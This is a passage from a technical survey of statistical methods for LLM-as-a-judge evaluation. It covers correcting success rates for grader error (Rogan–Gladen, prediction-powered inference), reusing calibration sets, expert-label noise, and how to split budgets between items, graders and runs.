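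Some of these shared errors may be reasonable answers. A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, and when 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, nine models that all choose the second aren't clearly wrong. But this doesn't explain all of the shared errors. Kohli found that shared difficulty accounted for only a small part of the lost accuracy on MNLI, and the same formula gave between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes for human annotators. The judges were also about as strongly correlated on a different benchmark, where they chose the better of two responses.

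Comparing panels with the best judge is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli could identify that judge only by comparing all nine with the human labels. An evaluator without such labels might choose a poor one. On MNLI, the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than the average individual judge, which was right 67.5% of the time. This may be why a 2024 study by Verga and others favoured panels, since according to Kohli it compared them with the average judge.

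Other results suggest that panels add little once the best judge is known. In Zhao and Li's study, averaging the three models gave a kappa of 0.55 with the official labels, while GPT alone reached 0.59. Calderon and colleagues found that combining models and prompts did no better than giving a single model a few worked examples. An evaluator who can afford about 100 expert marks will probably gain more by using them to choose one judge than by paying for eight more judges. Running the chosen judge several times reduces its random errors, but not the mistakes it makes every time.

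## Correcting a success rate for grader error

An evaluator who has expert marks for some responses can use them to correct a judge's success rate as well as to choose the judge. The marks are used to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, from which the evaluator can calculate an estimate of the true success rate. The corrected rate has a wider margin of error than the observed rate appears to have, because the sensitivity and specificity are also estimates.

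### The Rogan–Gladen estimate

Write θ for the true success rate, q₁ for the grader's sensitivity and q₀ for its specificity. Correct responses make up a share θ of the total, and the grader accepts a share q₁ of them. Incorrect responses make up the remaining 1 − θ, and the grader wrongly accepts a share 1 − q₀ of those. The observed success rate p is therefore

*p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)*

Collecting the terms in θ gives p = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ + (1 − q₀), and solving for θ gives

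*θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)*

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges.

Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity accepts 70% of responses. The estimated success rate is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.50 / 0.75, or 66.7%. The judge would accept 20% of the responses if all of them were wrong and 95% if all of them were right. The observed 70% is two thirds of the way from 20% to 95%, so about two thirds of the responses are correct.

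The formula can give impossible success rates. If the same judge accepted only 15% of the responses, the estimate would be −6.7%. Chance variation in a small sample can cause this, and so can a true specificity above 80%. Lee and colleagues replace estimates below 0% with 0% and those above 100% with 100%.

### The width of the interval

The corrected rate inherits random error from three places: the responses the judge marked, the estimate of its specificity and the estimate of its sensitivity. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance as

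*[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²*

where n is the number of responses that only the judge marked, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct responses in the calibration set, which experts marked too.

If experts mark 100 responses of each kind, the three terms in the example are 0.00021, 0.00018 and 0.00021. Their sum is 0.00060, and dividing by 0.75² gives 0.00106. The square root is 0.0326, so the 95% interval is 66.7% ± 6.4 points. The usual interval for the uncorrected score, 70% ± 2.8 points, is less than half as wide but excludes the corrected rate of 66.7%.

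More data of one kind helps only so much:

| Data available | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1,000 judge marks, 200 expert marks | ± 6.4 points |
| Unlimited judge marks, 200 expert marks | ± 5.2 points |
| 1,000 judge marks, 800 expert marks | ± 4.6 points |
| 1,000 judge marks, exact error rates | ± 3.8 points |

Because of the factors θ² and (1 − θ)², uncertainty about sensitivity matters more for a strong model, whose responses are mostly correct, and uncertainty about specificity matters more for a weak one. If the judge had accepted 30% of the responses instead of 70%, the estimate would be 13%, and Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the expert marks would put about 165 of the 200 on incorrect responses. That would narrow the interval from ± 9.8 points to ± 8.1. Selecting responses by the judge's verdicts to get this mix would distort the measured error rates. For example, a calibration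 set made up only of responses that the judge accepted would show a sensitivity of 100% for any judge.

For small calibration sets, Lee and colleagues add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each error-rate estimate before computing the interval. Here, this only raises the upper bound from 73.1% to 73.6%, leaving the lower bound at 60.3%. They also simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 judge marks and 200 expert marks per run. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true rate in about 95% of runs, whatever that rate was. The uncorrected intervals almost never contained it, except near the true rate at which the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel.

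The denominator causes the most trouble. *Youden's J* is the name for q₀ + q₁ − 1, the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for correct and incorrect responses. As J shrinks, the formula magnifies every random error. For a true rate of 66.7% and the same numbers of marks as before:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 0.75 | ± 6 points |
| 80% | 70% | 0.50 | ± 13 points |
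| 70% | 60% | 0.30 | ± 25 points |
| 60% | 50% | 0.10 | ± 78 points |

When J = 0, the judge accepts correct and incorrect responses equally often. Every model then gets the same score, so the score carries no information about θ, and the formula divides by zero.

### METR's division by 68%

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) divides the models' acceptance rates by 68%, the maintainers' acceptance rate for human patches, so a raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is the Rogan–Gladen formula for a grader that never accepts a bad patch (q₀ = 1), θ = p / q₁.

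METR describes the 50% as a percentage of the human baseline. Reading it as a corrected success rate requires four further assumptions. The first is that every human patch in the baseline deserved merging, so each rejection was a mistake. If five of the 15 rejected patches deserved rejection, the maintainers' sensitivity is 32 out of 42, or 76%, and the estimate falls to 45%. The second is that the maintainers never accept a bad patch. If they accept 5% of bad patches, the estimate is (0.34 − 0.05) / (0.68 − 0.05), or 46%. The third is that they accept good AI patches as often as good human ones. If they recognise AI code and accept only 60% of the good AI patches, the estimate rises to 57%. Finally, METR counted every patch that failed the automated tests as a rejection, so the fourth assumption is that none of those patches deserved merging.

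Even if all of this holds, the 68% comes from only 47 patches, and its 95% interval runs from about 55% to 81%. This alone means that an adjusted score of 50% could lie between roughly 42% and 62%. METR notes that its intervals leave this uncertainty out. METR gives the average gap between test scores and adjusted maintainer decisions as 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7, but uncertainty in the baseline means the gap could be from about 16 to 30 points, which is still well above zero. METR also tried a looser standard, under which a patch passes if the maintainer considers it at least 80% of the way to being ready. About 85% of the human patches meet that standard, so the adjustment is smaller, and the models' adjusted scores were again roughly half their test scores.

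### Prediction-powered inference

Rogan–Gladen uses the expert marks only to measure the judge's error rates. But if the calibration set is a random sample of the model's responses, the share that experts accepted is itself an estimate of the true success rate. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and others introduced in 2023, also uses this estimate.

Suppose the judge accepts 700 of 1,000 responses, and experts and the judge both mark 250 further responses chosen at random. The experts find 160 correct and 90 incorrect. The judge accepts 152 of the correct ones and 18 of the incorrect ones, so its sensitivity and specificity are again 95% and 80%. PPI then takes three steps:

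1. Find the judge's success rate on the large set, which is 70%.
2. On the calibration set, subtract the experts' rate from the judge's. The judge accepted 170 of 250 (68%) and the experts 160 (64%), so the judge was 4 points too generous.
3. Subtract this difference from the rate on the large set, which gives 66%.

PPI trusts the judge's marks equally whether the judge is good or bad. *PPI++*, a refinement by the same group, decides how much weight to give them. It starts from the experts' rate and adjusts it according to how the judge's rate on the large set differs from its rate on the calibration set:

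*estimate = experts' rate + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the calibration set)*

The judge accepted 70% of the large set and 68% of the calibration set, which suggests that the calibration set happened to contain slightly fewer correct responses. The weight λ determines how much of this 2-point difference to add to the experts' success rate of 64%. The best value of λ is the covariance between the experts' and the judge's marks, divided by the product of the variance of the judge's marks and 1 + m/n, where m is the number of expert-marked responses. Here λ is 0.1728 / (0.2176 × 1.25) = 0.635, so the estimate is 0.64 + 0.635 × 0.02, or 65.3%.

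All the methods so far fit this formula with different weights. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, a weight of 1 gives PPI, and a weight of 1/J gives Rogan–Gladen:

| Method | Weight λ | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' marks only | 0 | 64.0% | ± 6.0 points |
| PPI++ | 0.635 | 65.3% | ± 4.3 points |
| PPI | 1 | 66.0% | ± 4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.333 | 66.7% | ± 6.1 points |

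Rogan–Gladen is slightly worse here than using the experts' marks without the judge's. PPI++ is as precise as using about 480 expert marks alone, nearly twice the 250 the evaluator paid for.

### How the methods compare

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this ordering holds in general for large samples. If the calibration set is a random sample of the same model's responses and the judge is better than chance but imperfect, PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ with the best weight is at least as precise as PPI. For right-or-wrong marks, no other standard method is more precise than PPI++ in large samples, including maximum likelihood, which estimates the true rate, sensitivity and specificity as the values that make the observed marks most probable.

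The simulations used 2,000 responses, of which experts marked 1%, 5% or 10%. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, 70% or 80%, PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals. With a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals.

Chen and colleagues also used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, treated a random tenth of the votes as the calibration set, and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 judge all the comparisons. J was low, between 0.14 and 0.46. They estimated the share of votes that Claude Opus 4 won against each opponent, with 90% intervals:

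| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 points |
| PPI | 35 to 44 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 points |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals cover nearly the whole range from 0% to 100%. The raw judge scores did even worse, because their intervals never contained the true rate in half of the six combinations of judge and pair. The marks from such poor judges also seem to have added nothing to PPI++, since the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval of about 24 to 26 points by the ordinary formula.

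A better judge does help. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which describes a software library for these methods, reports a test on *R-Judge*, a set of conversations labelled by people. With 100 human marks per run, three versions of PPI narrowed the interval by 16% to 20% compared with the human marks alone, the same gain as using 143 to 157 human marks.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction beats using expert marks alone, assuming unlimited judge marks and equal sensitivity and specificity. The judge must be right at least 85.4% of the time, and the model's true success rate can't be too close to 0% or 100%. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, the true rate must lie between 17% and 83%. Many current models score above 83% on older benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena data, none of the seven judges they tested met these conditions, although Claude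 Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, the much smaller GPT-4.1 mini met them.

### Using one model's calibration set for another

Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that it may let an evaluator reuse expert marks across models, whereas PPI's correction is the judge's average error on one model's responses, which depends on the share of those responses that are correct.

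The judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity accepts 57.5% of responses from a model with a true success rate of 50%. If experts marked that model's responses, PPI will subtract 7.5 points. The judge accepts 87.5% of responses from a new model with a true rate of 90%. PPI with the old correction gives 80%, which is further from the truth than the raw score. Rogan–Gladen gives (0.875 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.75, or exactly 90%. This correction assumes only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both models.

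That requirement often fails. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, studied scoring programs that search a response for the words "Final answer" and compare what follows with the reference. They ran 36 models on 15 benchmarks and compared the programs' scores with those of a language model that agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 marks. For some models, the difference between the two scores was:

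| Model | Multiple-choice questions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.1 points | −10.8 points |
| Qwen3 32B | −23.8 points | −10.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | −23.3 points | −5.4 points |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 points | −30.4 points |

An evaluator who calibrated the multiple-choice program on Gemma's answers would conclude that its scores needed no correction, and would leave Qwen's score about 24 points too low. Even two sizes of Llama differ greatly, and the direction of the difference reverses between the two kinds of task. Nearly all of the larger Llama's loss in mathematics came from the program failing to find the answer in the response. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such differences to how the models format their answers and to overly rigid matching.

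A judge's error rates can also change because the models it grades improve. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that this can reverse a ranking. Suppose the judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions itself, gets 80 right, and accepts a model's answer whenever it matches its own. Models A and B both answer those 80 correctly, and A gets five more right while B gets ten more. The judge marks these extra correct answers wrong because they contradict its own. When the judge and a model both get a question wrong, their answers match, so the judge accepts the mistake. Model A therefore scores 95% and model B 90%, although their true rates are 85% and 90%. The judge accepts 94% of A's correct answers but only 89% of B's.

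Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with experts on 90% of responses can still overrate one model by 10 points and underrate another by 10. Without further assumptions, its raw scores can reliably rank two models only if their true success rates differ by more than 20 points.

Sharing one calibration set has another consequence that is easy to overlook. If an evaluator uses the same sensitivity and specificity for models A and B, the corrected difference between them is

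*θ(A) − θ(B) = [p(A) − p(B)] / J*

When two models share the same calibration and J is positive, the correction widens the gap between their scores but never changes which model is ahead. If the judge has ranked the models in the wrong order, the correction makes that mistake look bigger.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* demonstrates this with two subjects from the MMLU-Pro exam. The author compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B, using Mistral Large as one of the judges. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

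| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw marks | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

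In biology, Gemma was almost five points better than Qwen, but Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration estimated that it was 33 points worse, with an interval far from zero. The judge's J was 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by Qwen's 0.38 gives almost exactly the −33 in the table. PPI++ correctly placed Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about three times the true size, and its interval narrowly missed the true value.

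The author recommends measuring J separately for each model and checking the difference before sharing a calibration set. In biology, the difference was 0.29, with an interval of 0.13 to 0.46, so the check would have clearly detected it. In mathematics, J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The check would therefore have missed the problem, even though shared calibration gave a clear lead to one of two nearly equal models. The check also requires expert marks for both models, which removes much of the saving from sharing a calibration set.

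Using another model's calibration set with PPI++ doesn't avoid the problem. The same paper shows that the estimate is then unbiased only if the weight is 1/J, which makes it identical to the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

### Putting bounds on the judge's error rates

With few expert marks, the estimated error rates can take implausible values by chance and distort the corrected score. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit this problem by adding bounds to maximum likelihood estimation. Their method still looks for the true success rate, sensitivity and specificity that best fit all the marks, but sensitivity and specificity must fall within set ranges.

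The ranges for sensitivity and specificity are calculated from the expert marks, and each has a 75% probability of containing the rate. In the example with 250 expert marks, the ranges would be about 92% to 96% for sensitivity and 75% to 84% for specificity. With fewer marks, the ranges widen.

The method was tested on two real tasks, estimating how often a small model misclassified toxic comments and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. The mean squared error of its estimates was up to about 9% lower than with PPI++ or ordinary maximum likelihood, which is equivalent to having about 10% more expert marks. Also grouping the responses by the judge's confidence and estimating the error rates within each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative, equivalent to roughly 40% more expert marks. Both gains were largest when expert marks were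 scarce.

When the ranges come from the same expert marks, they add no new information about the judge. They reduce random error but introduce some bias, which doesn't shrink with more judge marks. Suppose an evaluator fixes the specificity of the earlier judge at 90% when it is really 80%. With the correct sensitivity and a huge number of judge marks, the estimate approaches (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.85, or 70.6%, instead of 66.7%. Shen and colleagues show that with enough data, ordinary maximum likelihood outperforms a version with wrong fixed values. They also show that for a model that succeeds 90% of the time, a small error in the assumed sensitivity shifts the estimate nine times as much as an equal error in the assumed specificity.

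### Estimating error rates without trusted marks

Sometimes an evaluator has several graders but no expert whose marks can be taken as correct. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this situation, which they developed to handle errors in patient records. It treats the true mark of each response as unknown and gives each grader its own sensitivity and specificity.

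The calculation can start with the majority vote as a first guess at the true marks. It estimates each grader's error rates from these guesses, then uses the error rates to calculate the probability that each response is correct, giving more weight to the better graders. Next, it re-estimates the error rates from those probabilities and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

For example, suppose the current estimates are 60% for the true success rate and, for each of three graders, 90% for sensitivity and 80% for specificity. Two graders accept a response and one rejects it. The probability that a response is correct and gets these marks is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.0486, and the probability that it is incorrect and gets them is 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0128. The response is therefore correct with probability 0.0486 / 0.0614, or 79%.

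Estimating both the true success rate and the graders' error rates from right-or-wrong marks requires at least three graders. Two graders produce four patterns of marks, whose shares must add up to 100%, so there are only three independent numbers for five unknowns (the true rate and two error rates for each grader). Three graders produce seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, but a second solution fits equally well, in which every true mark is reversed and every grader is worse than chance. The evaluator has to rule it out by assuming that most graders are better than chance.

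The most important assumption is that graders make their mistakes independently, given a response's true mark. Suppose 700 of 1,000 responses are correct and 300 are incorrect, but 100 of the incorrect ones contain a plausible error that no grader notices. The graders mark those 100 just as they mark correct responses. With enough data, the method will therefore estimate the true success rate at 80% instead of 70%, and it will calculate each grader's specificity from only the other 200 incorrect responses. Adding graders who miss the same errors makes the estimate look more certain but leaves it at 80%.

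In Kohli's experiment, nine LLM judges provided about as much information as two independent votes, which suggests that such shared errors are common. Dawid and Skene's method is therefore better suited to finding a careless annotator in a group of people who work separately than to replacing experts with a panel of similar language models.

### How much expert marking a judge can save

Since every safe correction needs some expert marks, the practical question is how many the judge can replace. For PPI++, Dorner and colleagues show that adding judge marks has the same effect as multiplying the number of expert marks by at most

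*1 / (1 − ρ²)*

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's and the experts' marks. The formula assumes unlimited judge marks. If ρ² is 0.3, for example, 100 expert marks can do the work of at most 143. They also prove that no other unbiased method can do better, provided that the marks are right-or-wrong, the calibration set is a random sample, and the method uses no further information about the responses.

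If the judge's agreement with experts is at least 50% but no higher than the model's true success rate, the squared correlation ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can reduce the number of expert marks needed by at most half.

For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge marks 100 of its responses wrongly. In the most favourable case, the judge accepts no wrong answers, so it rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 correct ones. A rejected response is then equally likely to be right or wrong, and only an expert can tell which. Here ρ² is 0.44, so each expert mark combined with the judge's marks is worth at most 1.8 expert marks used alone. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, which also gives 100 wrong marks on average, the maximum falls to 1.64.

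To estimate a success rate of about 90% to within ±3 points, experts need to mark about 384 responses without a judge, and at least 192 with a judge that is no more accurate than the model. This minimum falls in proportion to the judge's error rate, to 96 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model and to 48 if it makes a quarter as many.

Dorner and colleagues calculated the possible savings factor on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. The factor stayed below two except when the best models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Using the judge's confidence instead of a yes-or-no verdict raised the factor a little.

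The limit doesn't apply when marking an answer is much easier than producing one. A judge with a sound reference answer may recognise a correct solution that it couldn't have found itself, as GPT-4o did when Krumdick and colleagues gave it experts' references. The limit is most serious for new benchmarks without trusted references, where the evaluated model may be better than any available judge and expert time costs the most.

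### When the experts are wrong or divided

All of these corrections except Dawid and Skene's treat the expert marks as correct. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated the effect of errors in reference marks. Their setting was medical scans labeled by language models, but the arithmetic is the same for any reference. If 10% of 10,000 patients have a disease, and the labels wrongly mark 10% of the healthy patients as ill, then 1,900 patients are labeled ill but only 1,000 of them are. A flawless diagnostic model finds only those 1,000, so its measured sensitivity is 53%.

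When a strong model takes a benchmark, the rare cases are its wrong answers. Suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct and the judge grades all 1,000 correctly, but the experts wrongly reject 90 of the correct responses. The experts then reject 190 in total, and the judge rejects only 100 of those, so its measured specificity is 53% instead of 100%. The Rogan–Gladen correction lowers the judge's accurate score of 90% to (0.90 + 0.526 − 1) / 0.526, or 81%, which is the share that the experts accepted. PPI also gives 81%. Both formulas estimate how the experts would have graded all the responses, so the estimates include the experts' mistakes.

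A judge's measured error rates also depend on whether its mistakes fall on the same cases as the mistakes in the labels. In another example from Chavoshi and colleagues, 30% of patients are ill, the labels have a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the diagnostic model has 80% for both. The model's measured sensitivity can range from 61.8% to 81.6%, depending on how far its errors overlap with those in the labels. A judge that shares the experts' mistakes will therefore look better than it is. If the judge and the experts both mark against a faulty answer key, the calibration set measures how closely the judge follows the key, and the correction does not restore the points that a model loses to errors in the key.

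Better experts or a corrected key can fix mistakes like these, but not a calibration set in which competent experts dispute the right mark. Suppose a model's 1,000 responses include 600 that every expert accepts, 300 that every expert rejects and 100 that depend on a contested answer. Experts who accept the disputed responses will produce a corrected rate of about 70%, and those who reject them about 60%. Each rate is correct by its own standard, and collecting more marks would narrow the interval around each without closing the ten-point gap.

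Mixing the experts doesn't resolve the disagreement either. If six in ten experts accept the disputed responses and the evaluator assigns each response to one expert at random, the corrected rate will be about 66%, which neither the experts who accept those responses nor those who reject them would give. Dawid and Skene's method would instead estimate one true mark per response and could assign a high error rate to experts who consistently hold the minority view.

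## How many items and graders a reliable comparison needs

Anyone planning a comparison has to decide how many items to use, how many graders should mark each response, and how many times each model should answer each item. Increasing each number reduces a different part of the random error, so the best plan depends on where the error comes from.

### Splitting the variance of a score

*Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972 for educational tests, divides the variance of scores into parts with different causes. Suppose every model answers every item, and every grader marks every response. For comparing models, the variance of the error in one model's average score is

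*σ²(error) = σ²(MI)/n_i + σ²(MG)/n_g + σ²(MIG)/(n_i × n_g) + σ²(R)/(n_i × n_r) + σ²(E)/(n_i × n_g × n_r)*

where n_i is the number of items, n_g the number of graders and n_r the number of runs, meaning fresh answers to each item. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, uses nearly the same formula for LLM judges that mark one stored response per item several times. The table explains the five terms and gives each a made-up value for a benchmark scored from 0 to 5:

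| Term | Source of error | Variance | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI | A model is unusually good or bad at certain items | 0.40 | Items |
| MG | A grader favours certain models | 0.02 | Graders |
| MIG | A grader favours a model on certain items | 0.20 | Items × graders |
| R | A model's answers to the same item vary | 0.30 | Items × runs |
| E | A grader's marks vary from one occasion to the next | 0.10 | Items × graders × runs |

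With 50 items, one grader and one run, the terms are 0.008, 0.020, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.002, and sum to 0.040. A difference between two models must then be at least 1.96 × √(2 × 0.040) = 0.55 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. If the true difference is exactly 0.55, a comparison reaches significance only about half the time, so a careful plan needs a threshold some margin below the difference it aims to detect.

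An evaluator who can afford four times as many marks can spend them in three ways:

| Design | Marks per model | Error variance | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 items, 1 grader, 1 run | 50 | 0.0400 | 0.55 |
| 50 items, 1 grader, 4 runs | 200 | 0.0340 | 0.51 |
| 200 items, 1 grader, 1 run | 200 | 0.0250 | 0.44 |
| 50 items, 4 graders, 1 run | 200 | 0.0205 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited items, 1 grader, 1 run | Unlimited | 0.0200 | 0.39 |

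Four graders and 50 items give nearly as reliable a comparison here as one grader and unlimited items, because adding items doesn't reduce the 0.02 that comes from a grader favouring certain models.

The formula leaves out a grader's general leniency, which raises every model's score equally and so affects the scores but not comparisons between them. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) distinguishes *relative error*, which can change the models' ranking, from *absolute error*, which also includes shifts that all scores share. If graders' average marks have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, differences in leniency alone make a score from one grader uncertain by about ±0.6 points, however many items the grader marks. Averaging the marks of four graders halves that to ±0.3.

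The *generalizability coefficient* is the variance of the models' true scores divided by that variance plus the error variance. The intraclass correlation is a simple case. If the true scores in the example have a variance of 0.10, the coefficient is 0.10 / 0.14 = 0.71 for the smallest design and can't exceed 0.10 / 0.12 = 0.83 with one grader.

### How large the parts are on real benchmarks

Anand estimated these variances from about 350,000 judgments. Nine LLM judges scored 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) on questions from three chatbot benchmarks, using the same 0-to-5 rubric throughout. For the six judges that were current models, the results were:

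| Source of the questions | Highest possible coefficient with one judge | Judges needed for 0.8 with 30 items |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 0.918 | 1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.829 | 3 |
| MT-Bench | 0.798 | 5 |

With all nine judges, including a deliberately weak one and an outdated one, the limit for MT-Bench falls to 0.600 and the number of judges needed rises to 25. A reliability figure therefore means little unless the report names the judges it covers. Better instructions can also reduce the number of judges needed. When Anand replaced the general rubric with MT-Bench's own instructions, 1-to-10 scale and reference answers, the number fell from 18 to 3 on matched data.

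Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench reported in papers. Their median was 0.17 points on a 0-to-5 scale, and all 17 were below the 0.54 points needed for a reliable comparison with one judge and the benchmark's 80 questions. That threshold includes disagreement among all nine judges, so it is too strict for the narrower claim that one named judge prefers a model. But most readers will take such a result to mean that the model is better.

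The largest source of variance differs between benchmarks. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the variance of the average score on two other benchmarks. On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% and judges' disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between items accounted for about 80%. Messing recommends a small pilot with several judges and prompts to find the largest source before spending the main budget. For AILuminate, going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the cost. A design with 120 times the cost would reduce it by only another 5%.

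Confidence intervals that ignore variation between judges become less reliable as a benchmark grows. In Messing's simulation with comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the ordinary 95% interval from one judge and one prompt covered the average across all judges and prompts reasonably well with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. Coverage fell because the interval had narrowed around that one judge's result.

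Repeated runs help most when they produce new answers. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) had each model answer three times and judged each answer three times. Scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between answers as between repeated judgments of the same answer. The paper therefore recommends generating new answers before judging old ones again. The judge must also generate each repeated judgment anew. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeated requests had initially returned a stored copy of the judge's earlier reply, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

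More runs can't replace more items, though. The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work in a command line, gives intervals based only on reruns of the same 89 tasks. Four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other were clearly different by those intervals, but none were when Messing also included variation from the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent.

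### Dividing a fixed budget between items and raters

Human ratings cost far more than a model judge's, so benchmark makers have to choose between many items with few raters each and few items with many. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied this choice by simulation in *Forest vs Tree*, a paper from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research. They fitted a simulator to five sets of human ratings on matters such as comment toxicity and the safety of chatbot conversations. In each simulated test, model A gives answers with the same probabilities as the human raters, and model B's probabilities have some noise added. They then checked whether the data showed that A was better.

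The budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings in total, with 1 to 500 raters per item. Two of the four metrics show the contrast best. *Accuracy* compares the model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer. *Total variation* compares the full distributions, so a model that says "toxic" 60% of the time does well on a comment that 60% of raters call toxic. The table gives the smallest tested budget that revealed the difference at one noise level, and the number of raters per item that worked best at that budget:

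| Ratings | Accuracy: budget | Raters per item | Total variation: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) concludes that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This applies to metrics that use the whole range of raters' opinions; for accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five data sets.

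A short calculation shows why. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no items, and the raters who supply the reference answers are each right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them matches the reference, and a wrong reference gives the point to the wrong model. The expected gap between the models therefore shrinks by a factor of 2a − 1, where a is the accuracy of the reference. This is 0.80 with one rater and 0.944 with the majority of three. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so the strength of the evidence is proportional to

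*(2a − 1) × √(number of items)*

With 1,000 ratings, one rater per item gives 0.80 × √1000 = 25.3, and three raters on 333 items give 0.944 × √333 = 17.2. But this assumes that items cost nothing to write. If writing an item costs as much as ten ratings, the same budget buys 91 items with one rater or 77 with three, and three raters are better, at 8.3 compared with 7.6. Exams written by specialists are probably closer to this case. One rater per item is also a poor choice if the score itself matters, because a perfect model would score only 90%.

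The total variation results need more caution. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 raters per item covers about eight items. In the simulation, model B is never truly better than model A on any item, so eight can be enough. Real models have different strengths, and a weaker model could easily win on eight items that happen to suit it. Pandita and colleagues also simulated as many answers per item from each model as there were raters, so part of the benefit of adding raters may come from having more answers. They have not tested the recommendations by collecting new ratings.

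The same rater usually marks many items, which the simulation ignored. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when resampling real ratings. In the toxicity data, each group of raters had marked a batch of 20 comments. When the metric was accuracy, keeping these batches together raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500, still with one rater per item. For a metric that compares distributions, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

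The best split between items and raters for accuracy also changed on some data. For chatbot safety, the new method needed 5,000 ratings with 40 raters per item, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had needed 1,000 ratings with one rater per item. The studies generate ratings and add noise differently, and it isn't clear which is closer to real comparisons.

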